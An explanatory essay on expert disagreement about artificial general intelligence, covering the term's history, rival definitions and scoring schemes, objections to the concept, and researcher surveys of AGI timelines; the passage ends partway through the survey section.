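# Expert Disagreement over Artificial General Intelligence, and Whether Hype about It Distracts from Misinformation and Job Loss

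## Where the term AGI came from and what experts now dispute

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive tasks. Narrow AI does only one kind of task. A chess program, for example, can beat any human player but can't draft a letter. Several companies say AGI is their goal. Researchers disagree over whether it is a few years away, a long way off, impossible or already here, and some think the term is too vague for the question to have an answer. A separate dispute is whether hype about AGI, meaning claims that go beyond the evidence, draws attention away from the harms of AI systems already in use, chiefly misinformation and job loss.

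Most of the current argument is about large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. An LLM is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable settings called parameters. In training, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns probabilities to the words that might come next. An automatic procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the word that actually follows more probable. Repeating this over an enormous body of text produces a model that can continue almost any passage. Developers then train the model further to answer questions, reason through problems and use tools such as a search engine.

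Scaling means improving such a model by adding computing power, data and parameters without changing the basic method. Much of the disagreement depends on the technical question of how far scaling can go. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as exam questions or programming jobs, that researchers use to score AI systems. A timeline is a forecast of when AGI will arrive under a stated definition. The definition matters because two people who both say "2035" may mean quite different events.

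### Early forecasts and the funding collapses

Before AI was a field, Turing (1950) asked "Can machines think?" in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He replaced the question with a game, because answering it from the ordinary use of the words would turn it into something like an opinion poll. In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. A machine then takes the man's place, and the test is whether the interrogator is wrong as often. Turing expected that in about fifty years computers would play well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. He called the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion", but he also expected that by the end of the century people would speak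 of machines thinking without anyone contradicting them.

Artificial intelligence got its name, and much of its early confidence, from a funding request. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked for ten men to spend two months at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956, working from the conjecture that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They thought one summer could bring "a significant advance" on at least one of several problems, including language, abstraction and machines that improve themselves. They thought the main obstacle was people's inability to write good enough programs, not a shortage of computing power, which is nearly the reverse of what believers in scaling now hold. The roboticist Rodney Brooks points out that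 the opening of the proposal does not describe what human intelligence is.

Bold predictions followed, and later writers have repeated some of them carelessly. For *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, written for the grant-making Open Philanthropy Project, Muehlhauser (2016) checked the original texts. The best-known forecast comes from Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, who wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Histories usually date the line to 1965, but Muehlhauser traces it to 1960 and finds it weaker in context. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in rough manual work, face-to-face services and some kinds of problem solving, so he was not forecasting an economy without workers. Machines still did not reach the capability he predicted in that time. A 1957 prediction that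 a computer would be world chess champion within ten years also failed, as IBM's Deep Blue did not beat the reigning champion until 1997.

In 1959 I. J. Good, a British mathematician and cryptographer, guessed that a "really useful artificial brain" would take twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, if it came within the century at all. He reasoned that such a machine could design a better one and that an "explosion" of progress would follow, which writers now call an intelligence explosion. In 1962 he changed his estimate to 1978, and by 1970 he had moved it to about 1994, give or take ten years.

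In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder, as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in three to eight years. This famous quotation deserves less weight than it gets, because Minsky denied having said it, a researcher who had spent time with the reporter complained of imaginary quotations, and the article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong. In 1967 Minsky had published a vaguer but still optimistic forecast that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

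Not everyone shared the optimists' view. At a panel discussion in 1961, John McCarthy told John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs who claimed no expertise in computers, that Pierce's general picture of the subject was almost completely false. Pierce was unmoved, and when Minsky offered some bets on what computers would eventually do, Pierce answered, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" Claude Shannon, who founded information theory and co-signed the Dartmouth proposal, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came.

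Funders lost patience in stages. In 1966 an American advisory committee reported that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text and that there was no immediate prospect of it, and the US government cancelled its funding for translation projects. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published proofs of the limits of simple neural networks, and funding for neural-network research nearly disappeared afterwards. (Networks with many layers later became the standard technique for translation and image recognition, as Holloway's *The First AI Winter* notes, and LLMs belong to the same family.) In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed the field for a British research council and found that no part of it had made the impact its researchers had promised. The British government ended support for AI research in all but two universities, and DARPA, the US military's research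 agency, cut its funding at around the same time.

Funding returned in the 1980s for expert systems, programs that capture a specialist's decision-making in one narrow area. One of them configured customers' orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. The phrase "AI winter" comes from a 1984 panel, held near the height of the boom, where senior researchers warned that inflated expectations could end in one. A reference article, *AI winter*, dates the collapse of the market for Lisp machines, computers built to run AI programs, to 1987, and lists two major winters, 1974–80 and 1987–93. The periods are less clear-cut than this list suggests, since the AI scientist Nils Nilsson, in his history of the field, called roughly 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes", a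 span that includes most of the first winter.

People who distrust today's forecasts often cite this record, and it does show that leading experts can be badly wrong about their own field. But it contains fewer failed forecasts than the usual story of repeated hype suggests. Muehlhauser tentatively concludes that the enthusiasm of the 1980s was mainly about profitable narrow programs, and that few experts after about 1973 discussed human-level machines as a medium-term prospect. If he is right, the record contains one large failed forecast of general machine intelligence, made by a few prominent people, followed by a commercial boom and bust in narrow programs. A single failed forecast is limited evidence about whether today's forecasts are wrong.

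### How the term spread

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland. Gubrud argued that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI could set off an arms race too fast for anyone to control. He used the term for systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can do essentially any industrial or military job that would otherwise need a human mind. He added that these systems need not be conscious, since his concern was whether a state could run its factories and armies without people.

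The term caught on independently of Gubrud's paper. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI and wanted a title less provocative than "Real AI". Shane Legg, who had worked for Goertzel and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. He disliked the obvious alternative, "strong AI", because it made existing systems "weak", which seemed rude to the people who built them, and because philosophers already used it for a thesis about whether machines have minds. He dates the book to 2005, while IBM's account of the term gives 2007.

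In the 1990s, anyone who talked of building real thinking machines was considered "a nutcase", Goertzel told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a *Scientific American* article of September 2026. Bengio, in *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, now describes human-level capability across a broad range of cognitive work as the declared goal of the leading AI companies. When OpenAI released its model Astra on 3 September 2026, it said that AGI might have arrived or be imminent. The term's meaning has also shifted. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, complains that many people who now say "AGI" mean superintelligence, that is, AI well beyond human ability, or are really asking whether a machine is conscious.

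### The positions

The heads of AI companies have been the most visible people to expect AGI within years. *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman, who said systems pointing towards AGI were "coming into view", and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who thought AGI could come as early as 2026.

Others think AGI is possible but far off, usually because they think current systems lack something that more scaling will not supply. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said in early 2025 that "just scaling up LLMs" would not lead to human-level AI. Joscha Bach, who like Goertzel worked on AGI before it was fashionable, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should learn and reason much better than people do after reading far less. Goertzel says Astra speeds up his work but lacks a creative spark.

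A smaller group holds that no method will ever produce AGI. The librarian Mortimer Taube argued in 1961 that Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of formal logical systems, rules out machine intelligence. Turing had already answered this type of argument in 1950, pointing out that nobody had proved that human minds escape the same limits. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus is often included in this group, but Muehlhauser reads his 1965 attack on AI as a much narrower claim about computers programmed with the methods of that period.

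Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in a 2023 essay that AGI was already here because LLMs could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions. His examples are a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, and the first LLMs, which were general but barely articulate.

Finally, some doubt that the idea of AGI is well formed. Turing's remark about "Can machines think?" is an early example. Even Goertzel, who likes the term, grants that no real system will ever be totally general and that nobody has a fully clear idea of what "intelligence" means. Someone who takes these doubts seriously will suspect that part of the dispute is about words. That person and Agüera y Arcas could agree on every task that Astra can and can't perform and still disagree about whether it is AGI. But LeCun and Altman made different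 predictions about what scaling would produce, so agreeing on a definition would not settle their disagreement.

### The claim about distraction

The distraction argument holds that attention to AGI reduces the attention, money or regulation that goes to present harms. People often mix it with scepticism about AGI, as in the remarks of Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt. He told Barfield that companies have made big investments that "have to pay off", and that their warnings about dangerous AI serve to make everyone else dependent on them. He thinks that matching human intelligence will take a long time, if it ever happens, and he worries far more about harms such as discrimination by existing systems. These are claims about motives, timing and priorities, and he does not say in them that present harms would get more attention if the talk of AGI stopped.

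The claim that hype about AGI distracts from misinformation and job loss is about cause and effect in newsrooms, budgets and legislatures, so predicting when AGI will arrive does not settle it. Someone who expects AGI by 2030 may believe that governments are neglecting job loss because they are fascinated by AGI, or that governments can handle both. One person who thinks AGI is a fantasy may blame the hype for weak rules on misinformation. Another may deny that it distracts anyone, because the rules would have been weak anyway or because alarm about AGI has made politicians more willing to regulate all kinds of AI. Even if governments are neglecting present harms, that alone would not show that talk of AGI is the cause.

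Calling talk about AGI "hype" assumes that the forecasts are unfounded. Whether they are is a separate question from whether the talk crowds out other subjects, since well-founded talk could do so and groundless talk might not.

When AGI might arrive also affects how much attention it should get. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a programme on AI and its risks at Cambridge, accepts that Altman and Amodei may be too optimistic about dates but argues that people should take the possibility of AGI seriously anyway, as they would the chance of another giant pandemic. If he is right, AGI deserves some attention even when that leaves less for other problems, though someone who puts the chance of AGI near zero has no reason to accept that tradeoff.

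## Competing definitions of AGI, and the objection that none is sound

Nearly every definition of AGI in use compares a machine with people, but they differ on which people and which tasks to use. They also differ on whether the machine must have particular mental abilities or only has to produce good results.

### A threshold or a ladder

OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Part of the definition's appeal is that an economist could in principle check whether a system meets it. But OpenAI did not specify how much work counts as "most", or whether to measure it in tasks, hours or wages. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, point out that such company definitions also leave open whether the human standard is the best person at each task, someone picked at random, or an average. Ben Mann, a co-founder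 of Anthropic, prefers a more exact test. An AI passes his "Economic Turing Test" for a job if it does the work and gets hired without revealing that it is an AI, and his threshold is passing for half of all jobs, weighted by money.

Leaked documents about OpenAI's dealings with Microsoft, one of its investors, tied the declaration of AGI to $100 billion in profits. Microsoft would have no right to benefit from OpenAI's work after that declaration, so Fletcher and Khan argue that the threshold may reward both companies for delay and vagueness. Elon Musk claimed in a lawsuit against OpenAI that GPT-4, a model from 2023, was already a form of AGI.

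"Levels of AGI", first published in 2023 by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, grades systems on performance and generality instead of setting a single threshold for AGI. Generality is either narrow or general. Performance has six levels, starting from Level 0 for no AI. Level 1 is "Emerging", which *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) describes as somewhat better than an unskilled person. Level 2, "Competent", requires a system to perform at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks. Level 3 requires the 90th percentile, Level 4 the 99th, and Level 5 requires outperforming everyone. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, is a narrow system at Level 4. The general-purpose systems of about 2024 reach only Level 1, according to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025).

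According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Morris and colleagues judge a system by what it can do, regardless of how it does it. They think a body would make a system more general but do not require one. They do require metacognitive skills, such as the ability to learn.

Readers have understood the scheme in different ways. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, points to its separate axis for autonomy, meaning how far a system acts without human direction, and lists it among definitions based on a system pursuing its own goals. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) takes it to mean that current systems are "Competent" narrow AI and have not reached any level of AGI. Numbered levels have therefore not been enough to make readers agree on whether a chatbot has reached any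 level of AGI. *Defining AI Agents* summarises a further objection, to the generality axis, from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel. They think it is a mistake to treat generality as a yes-or-no matter, and they propose five degrees based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied those tasks are.

### Testing a machine as psychologists test people

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and 31 colleagues (2025) define AGI as a machine whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a "well-educated adult". They test for this with Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that psychologists developed over more than a century by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together. The theory divides general intelligence into broad abilities, such as reasoning about unfamiliar problems, and divides those into narrow ones. One standard list has sixteen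 broad abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory abilities and formed ten domains from the rest.

Each domain is worth ten points, divided among narrow abilities, and 100 points means AGI. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has two points for deduction, four for induction, two for theory of mind (working out what other people know or believe), and one each for planning and adaptation. GPT-5 earned seven of these ten points, losing two on induction and one on adaptation, which tests whether a system can work out an unstated sorting rule from simple feedback on its answers.

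| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory: storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory: retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

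Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a score 30 points higher than GPT-4's. Ten of those points come from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 scored zero, and most of the rest come from mathematics and reasoning.

Both models failed completely at storing new memories. The tests are ordinary tasks, such as recalling the name of someone the user met the day before or laying out a balance sheet to a standard discussed earlier in the week. On retrieval, both models got four of the six points for producing ideas fluently and none of the four for avoiding hallucinations (false statements presented as fact). GPT-5 also scored zero on visual reasoning, which includes judging whether one shape is a rotated copy of another. OpenAI has released stronger models since, so the 57% describes the AI of 2025.

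Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks and give examples rather than publishing a fixed set of questions, and they let anyone grade a system by hand with the best tests available. This makes it harder for a company to raise its score by training on the answers, but two graders can arrive at different totals. They say that weighting the ten scores equally is only one reasonable choice and that the total can mislead. Their example is a system that scores 90% overall but zero for memory storage, which would be badly impaired by a kind of amnesia. They recommend reporting all ten scores alongside the total.

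The choice of weights can change a system's score substantially. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same psychological theory but gives half of the total weight to sensorimotor ability, roughly sensing and moving. A system with flawless cognitive scores and no body could score 100% under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition but only 50% under this formula. The psychological theory is well tested, but it does not determine the weights. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which proposes a framework for judging claims about AGI, makes the same criticism of how researchers adapt human tests to machines and add up the results. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) argues that existing measures lack robust comparisons with human performance. This matters for a standard based on the "well-educated adult", because full marks require mastery in all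 ten domains and many graduates would presumably fall short.

### Learning quickly, and inventing like Einstein

François Chollet, the AI researcher behind the ARC puzzle benchmarks, defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. He objects to judging it by a list of skills because, as Fletcher and Khan explain, a developer can get a high score on almost any known task with enough training data, and the score then reveals little about how the system would cope with something new. On this view, two systems with identical abilities may differ greatly in intelligence if one needed a thousand times more practice. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) quotes Chollet's practical sign of AGI, which is that it will have arrived when nobody can create benchmarks that are easy for people but impossible for AI.

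Two older academic definitions also avoid lists of human skills. In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments. Pei Wang defines it as the capacity to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources, which would exclude a system that succeeds only by brute force.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, gives the most demanding definition. *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (Marcus, 2026) quotes an interview he gave at Davos in January 2026, in which he said that an AGI must have all the cognitive capabilities that humans have, "and I mean all". It would have to come up with a breakthrough conjecture in mathematics, not just solve a hard problem. It would also have to produce a theory of physics comparable to general relativity and found a new genre of art, as Picasso or Mozart did. He included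 physical intelligence too, citing elite athletes. He thinks these demands are fair because human brains have managed all of them.

No single person has managed all of them, though. Hassabis's definition requires one machine to match the best of humanity, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues explicitly reject a composite of many people's knowledge and skills. Hassabis also differs from his own company, Google DeepMind, which in 2025 described AGI as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks" (quoted in Fletcher and Khan).

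### Capability, deployment and transformation

Some definitions are about what a machine can do, and others are about what happens to the world once people use it. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages. Capability exists when some system can first do the thing in question, probably inside the company that built it. Deployment comes when widely used products or everyday work incorporate the system. Transformation starts when the effects on productivity, jobs, security or international politics become large enough to measure. (Large language models drafted most of the RAND report, and the researchers checked and revised it, so it is best read as a synthesis of other people's work.)

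The gaps between these stages can be long. American factories took two to four decades after adopting electricity to show productivity gains across the sector. AI may spread faster, because companies can deliver software over the internet almost instantly, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. A very capable system might also help with its own deployment. But with a gap of any size, a computer scientist who forecasts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who expects no major effect on employment until 2045 could both be right, because computer scientists are usually forecasting when the capability will arrive and economists when it will transform the economy.

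Sarma and colleagues list several other definitions, which the stages help to sort. Three concern capability: AI that matches the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, which some forecasters call "top-human-expert-dominating AI"; AI that can do all or nearly all of the research needed to build better AI; and AI that can carry out original science from hypothesis to experiment. "Transformative AI" belongs to the third stage. Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, defined it in 2016 as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The $100 billion profit threshold requires deployment as well as capability, since an unused system earns nothing. Hendrycks and colleagues object that narrow technologies such as the iPhone can also generate billions, so profit is poor evidence of general intelligence.

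The stage someone has in mind also affects what they think governments should do. A dangerous capability can matter before anyone sells a product that has it, while a labour ministry can often wait until employment visibly changes. In RAND's 2024 wargames, participants' policy recommendations varied widely with how they defined AGI and how much warning they expected.

### An imaginary office worker

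Suppose a company builds a system that can do every remote office job as well as the median professional in that job. It has no body. It forgets everything when a session ends, so someone has to start each session by giving it the notes and files from earlier ones.

| Definition | Is the system AGI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | No, as worded | It equals the median professional but does not outperform people. If matching them is enough, the answer depends on whether remote office work is "most" valuable work. |
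| "Levels of AGI" | Probably, at Level 2 | It performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, and it needs no body. The doubt is whether learning that disappears after each session counts as learning. |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | No, 90% at most | It gets nothing for memory storage. Having no body costs it nothing. |
| Chollet | Impossible to tell | The description covers the system's skills but not how much data and practice it needed to acquire them. |
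| Hassabis | No | It lacks lasting memory, physical skill and the ability to invent at Einstein's level. |
| Top-human-expert-dominating AI | No | It matches the typical professional and not the best one. |
| Transformative AI | Not yet | Building the system changes little until firms put it to work. |

Improving the system could bring it closer to some definitions but not others. A lasting memory could raise its score to 100% under the definition from Hendrycks and colleagues, but Hassabis would still say it is not AGI. A body would bring it closer to Hassabis's definition and widen the range of paid work it could do, which matters for OpenAI's definition, but it would not raise the Hendrycks score. If the system became better than every office professional, it would meet the "outperform" part of OpenAI's charter, but someone would still have to decide whether office work amounts to most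 of the economy.

The most interesting disagreement is over the system's use of notes and files in place of lasting memory. Morris and colleagues care only about results, so they would count good work that the system produces from its notes. Hendrycks and colleagues call this kind of workaround a "capability contortion", in which strength in one ability covers for the absence of another, and they test the underlying abilities so that workarounds don't count. They also argue that feeding a model its past in this way takes a lot of computation and fails on work that depends on days or weeks of accumulated context. If they are right, the imaginary system could not exist in this form, because many office jobs depend on such context. The disagreement would then matter less in practice, since a system without lasting memory would fail on results too.

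### The objection that AGI is the wrong target

Because definitions disagree about whether the same system counts as AGI, some researchers would rather drop the term as a goal. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that talk of AGI makes six existing problems in AI research worse. The one most relevant to the dispute over definitions is the "illusion of consensus". People assume that everyone who uses a familiar term is working towards the same thing, so they don't argue openly about what the goal should be.

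Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think that defining AGI imprecisely also produces bad science. A researcher who has not defined the goal precisely cannot say what result would count as failure, and can usually interpret an experiment as progress. The word "general" is also imprecise. They count eight meanings of it in machine learning, including the variety of tasks a system performs, the variety of data it handles, and whether it saw the test material in training. They say most papers do not define generality even when their argument depends on it.

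Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also complain that definitions of AGI contain value judgements that look like technical choices. OpenAI's charter makes economic value the measure of success, but choosing it over other kinds of value needs a justification. Incentives can keep a poor goal in place for years, as when researchers compete for the top score on a benchmark that has little bearing on real use. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suspect that ARC has this problem too, despite Chollet's intentions. Finally, they object that companies promise systems that will serve everyone and match experts in every field, while most of those people and experts have no say in the design.

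They recommend pursuing many specific goals at once, chosen by a wider group of people. They acknowledge that researchers could instead keep AGI as a goal and define it better. They concede that Morris and colleagues have made some progress on this, and they cannot rule out more. But they argue that people embrace AGI largely out of a desire for a single unifying goal, which conflicts with having many, and that people attach so much cultural promise to the words "intelligence" and "generality" that no careful definition will keep the hype out.

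This argument is stronger on what researchers should aim for than on whether claims about AGI can be true or false. Someone could accept all of it and still ask when a machine will be able to do most office jobs. Dan Hendrycks seems to have held both positions within a year. *Superintelligence Strategy*, which he published with Schmidt and Wang in March 2025, seven months before *A Definition of AGI*, called AGI a vague and less useful goalpost for policy. It favored watching for three specific capabilities: sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. An AI that can help someone design a virus is dangerous even if it lacks many other human abilities.

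Krakauer's objection is about the word "general". In psychology, "general intelligence" refers to the tendency of people who do well on one kind of test to do well on others, which is different from having many abilities. To measure this tendency, psychologists look for the single combination of scores that accounts for as much of the variation between people as possible, typically 40–60%. Krakauer ran the same kind of analysis on 39 AI models from 2019 to 2025, using 14 benchmarks as the tests. On a set of four benchmarks, a single combination of scores accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards, when companies began to specialise in step-by-step reasoning. Krakauer takes this drop as a sign that AI systems are becoming more specialised even as they all improve.

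The evidence for that decline is weak. The 64% comes from only four models, which Krakauer grants are too few to confirm a second factor. Correlations can also shrink simply because most models score near the top of a benchmark, which leaves little variation to explain.

Better data would still not show that AGI is a confused idea. Krakauer's statistic describes a group of models, so it cannot show whether a particular model can do everything a person can. If every model could do everything perfectly, their scores would not vary and there would be no general factor to find. His point does count against Hendrycks and colleagues in one respect. They took their list of abilities from intelligence research, but adding up ten scores measures breadth, which is not what psychologists mean by general intelligence.

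Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, makes a more sweeping claim in mathematical form, that there is no such thing as AGI in an absolute sense. In this framework, an agent can be AGI only relative to four other things. These are a family of tasks, a probability distribution that fixes how often each task comes up, a way of scoring performance, and a budget of resources such as computing power and time. The agent must then satisfy nine axioms. The breadth axiom, for example, is

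P(score ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ

for a task drawn at random from the distribution, where θ is the pass mark and δ is the share of failures allowed. Other axioms cover adapting to a new task, transferring what the agent learned on earlier ones, and using tools.

Majumdar's central theorem is that the same agent can be AGI under one distribution of tasks and fail to be AGI under another. The proof takes one task the agent does well and one it does badly, sets the pass marks between the two scores, and makes each task the whole of its own distribution. This shows that the distribution matters. But nobody who talks about general intelligence has in mind a world with only one task, and the theorem does not show that the agent's status would change between two realistic mixes of human work.

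Majumdar also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can stop an agent from qualifying as AGI, but the proof supports this only for an agent that is already close to the failure limit. Suppose that the definition allows failure on 5% of tasks and the agent fails on 1%. If a share η of the distribution moves to a task that the agent always fails, its failure rate becomes 0.01(1 − η) + η, which exceeds 5% only when η is more than about 4%.

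Majumdar also argues that no computer program could correctly certify AGI in every case. Theorists have long known that this limit applies to almost any interesting question about what a program will do, but engineers still test software. The useful part of the paper is its demand that anyone who claims AGI specify the tasks, their proportions and the cost. OpenAI's charter does not meet this demand. Hendrycks and colleagues come much closer by listing the tasks and their weights.

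### Vague concepts can have clear cases

A natural reply to all three objections is that a concept can be vague and still have clear cases. Nobody can say exactly how many hairs a man must lose to be bald, but some men are bald and others are not. A pocket calculator is not AGI under any of the definitions above. A machine would be AGI under all the definitions of capability if it had a body and a lasting memory and could do every job better than any person, learn new ones faster and make discoveries on Einstein's scale. A forecast about that machine has a definite meaning, even if nobody can say exactly where AGI begins.

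The reply also works against the claim that AGI is merely relative. The meaning of "tall" depends on whether it describes a child or a basketball player, but people use the word without trouble once they know the comparison. Majumdar observes that humans would not count as general in the formal sense either, because human abilities suit a limited range of circumstances. That seems to be a reason to define AGI relative to the tasks people do, as most definitions already try to do. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that contested concepts can be useful, citing privacy and fairness, which people continue to debate productively.

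But this reply is limited, because baldness is roughly a matter of how much hair someone has, whereas the definitions of AGI involve several quantities that can vary separately. A system can be far better than people at mathematics and far worse at remembering what happened yesterday, and there is no agreed way to weigh one against the other. GPT-5 and the imaginary office worker are both cases of this kind. Clear cases at the extremes therefore do little to settle whether a system in the middle qualifies, and a company with a contract or a share price at stake is most likely to announce AGI when its system is in the middle.

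### How much disagreement about dates is left

Much of the spread in forecasts comes from differing definitions. In one large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 69 years earlier than that for the full automation of labour.

Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies' claims, compares two forecasts by Hassabis, who heads an AI laboratory. At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said that AGI was five to ten years away, which Marcus renders as 2031 to 2036. A few months later, at Stanford, he said 2030, give or take a year. Marcus shares the definition Hassabis used at Davos, and he accepts the Davos range but rejects the Stanford one. In this small example, two people who share a definition are only a few years apart, though Hassabis may not have had the same demanding definition in mind at Stanford. Marcus also co-wrote *A Definition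 of AGI*, which requires neither Einstein's inventiveness nor a body, so a person can evidently support more than one definition.

Other evidence suggests that much disagreement remains. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines. Their best example is a 2025 survey question that avoids the word AGI. It asked experts to estimate the chance that by 2040 AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a short list of famous problems in mathematics. A quarter of the experts put it at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%. Solving one of these problems is about as clear as a milestone in AI gets, so differing definitions can hardly explain the gap.

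Nobody seems to have measured how much of the disagreement over AGI would disappear if everyone used one definition. When forecasts differ by many decades, it is probably mostly because forecasters are predicting different events, particularly when one is dating a capability and another its effects on the economy. Sarma and colleagues trace the remaining disagreement to three questions of fact: whether scaling up current methods will be enough, how quickly AI would improve once it contributed to its own development, and how fast the rest of the economy would adopt it.

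## What surveys of researchers and forecasting platforms show

Surveys and forecasting platforms since the end of 2024 have produced dates for human-level AI ranging from 2028 to 2098. Some of that spread is real disagreement about how fast AI will improve, but much of it depends on who answered, which threshold they had in mind, and whether they were asked for a year or a probability.

### Polls before 2016

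*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes early polls that gave no consistent answer. In 1972 Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show intelligence at an adult human level, and far more chose fifty years or longer than twenty years or less. In 2006, at a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth summer project, 41% of those who voted thought machines would need more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% thought they never would. Three years later, 21 people at a conference on AGI put a 50% chance on a machine passing the Turing test by 2040 and doing Nobel-level research by 2045. People who attend an AGI conference presumably think AGI is worth working on, so who was polled probably explains part of the difference.

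Müller and Bostrom ran their own, larger poll in 2012 and 2013. They invited about 550 people from four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in two AGI conferences in Oxford, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited living authors in the field. They received 170 responses. To avoid terms that respondents might associate with a particular camp, they coined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Respondents assumed that science would continue without major disruption and gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% probability of HLMI. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. Some respondents ticked "never" instead, 4% for the 50% level and 16.5% for the 90% level, and Müller and Bostrom left those answers out of the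 averages.

The date of 2040 depends heavily on one group's answers. Participants from the AGI conferences gave 72 of the 170 responses, with a median of 2040, while the medians of the other three groups fell between 2048 and 2050. Only 29 of the most-cited authors replied. Some people also seem to have answered carelessly, since nearly 18% ticked a box to indicate that no method would ever contribute to HLMI, about four times as many as ticked "never" for a 50% chance of it.

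### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run the largest series of surveys on this question, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It also uses the term HLMI, but for a much harder threshold, reached when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are told to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider whether the machines are feasible, regardless of whether anyone adopts them. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, points out that "every task" includes physical work, which makes this stricter than most definitions of AGI. The first AI Impacts survey, in 2016, gave a date of 2061 for HLMI. That this is later than Müller and Bostrom's 2040 is not good evidence that experts became more pessimistic, because the two surveys defined HLMI so differently.

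AI Impacts also asks about the full automation of labour (FAOL), the point at which people could build machines to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Again, the question is about feasibility, not adoption. The table gives the year in which the combined forecast reaches a 50% chance of FAOL.

| Survey | Respondents | HLMI | Years until HLMI | FAOL | Gap between the two |
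|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 | 56 years |

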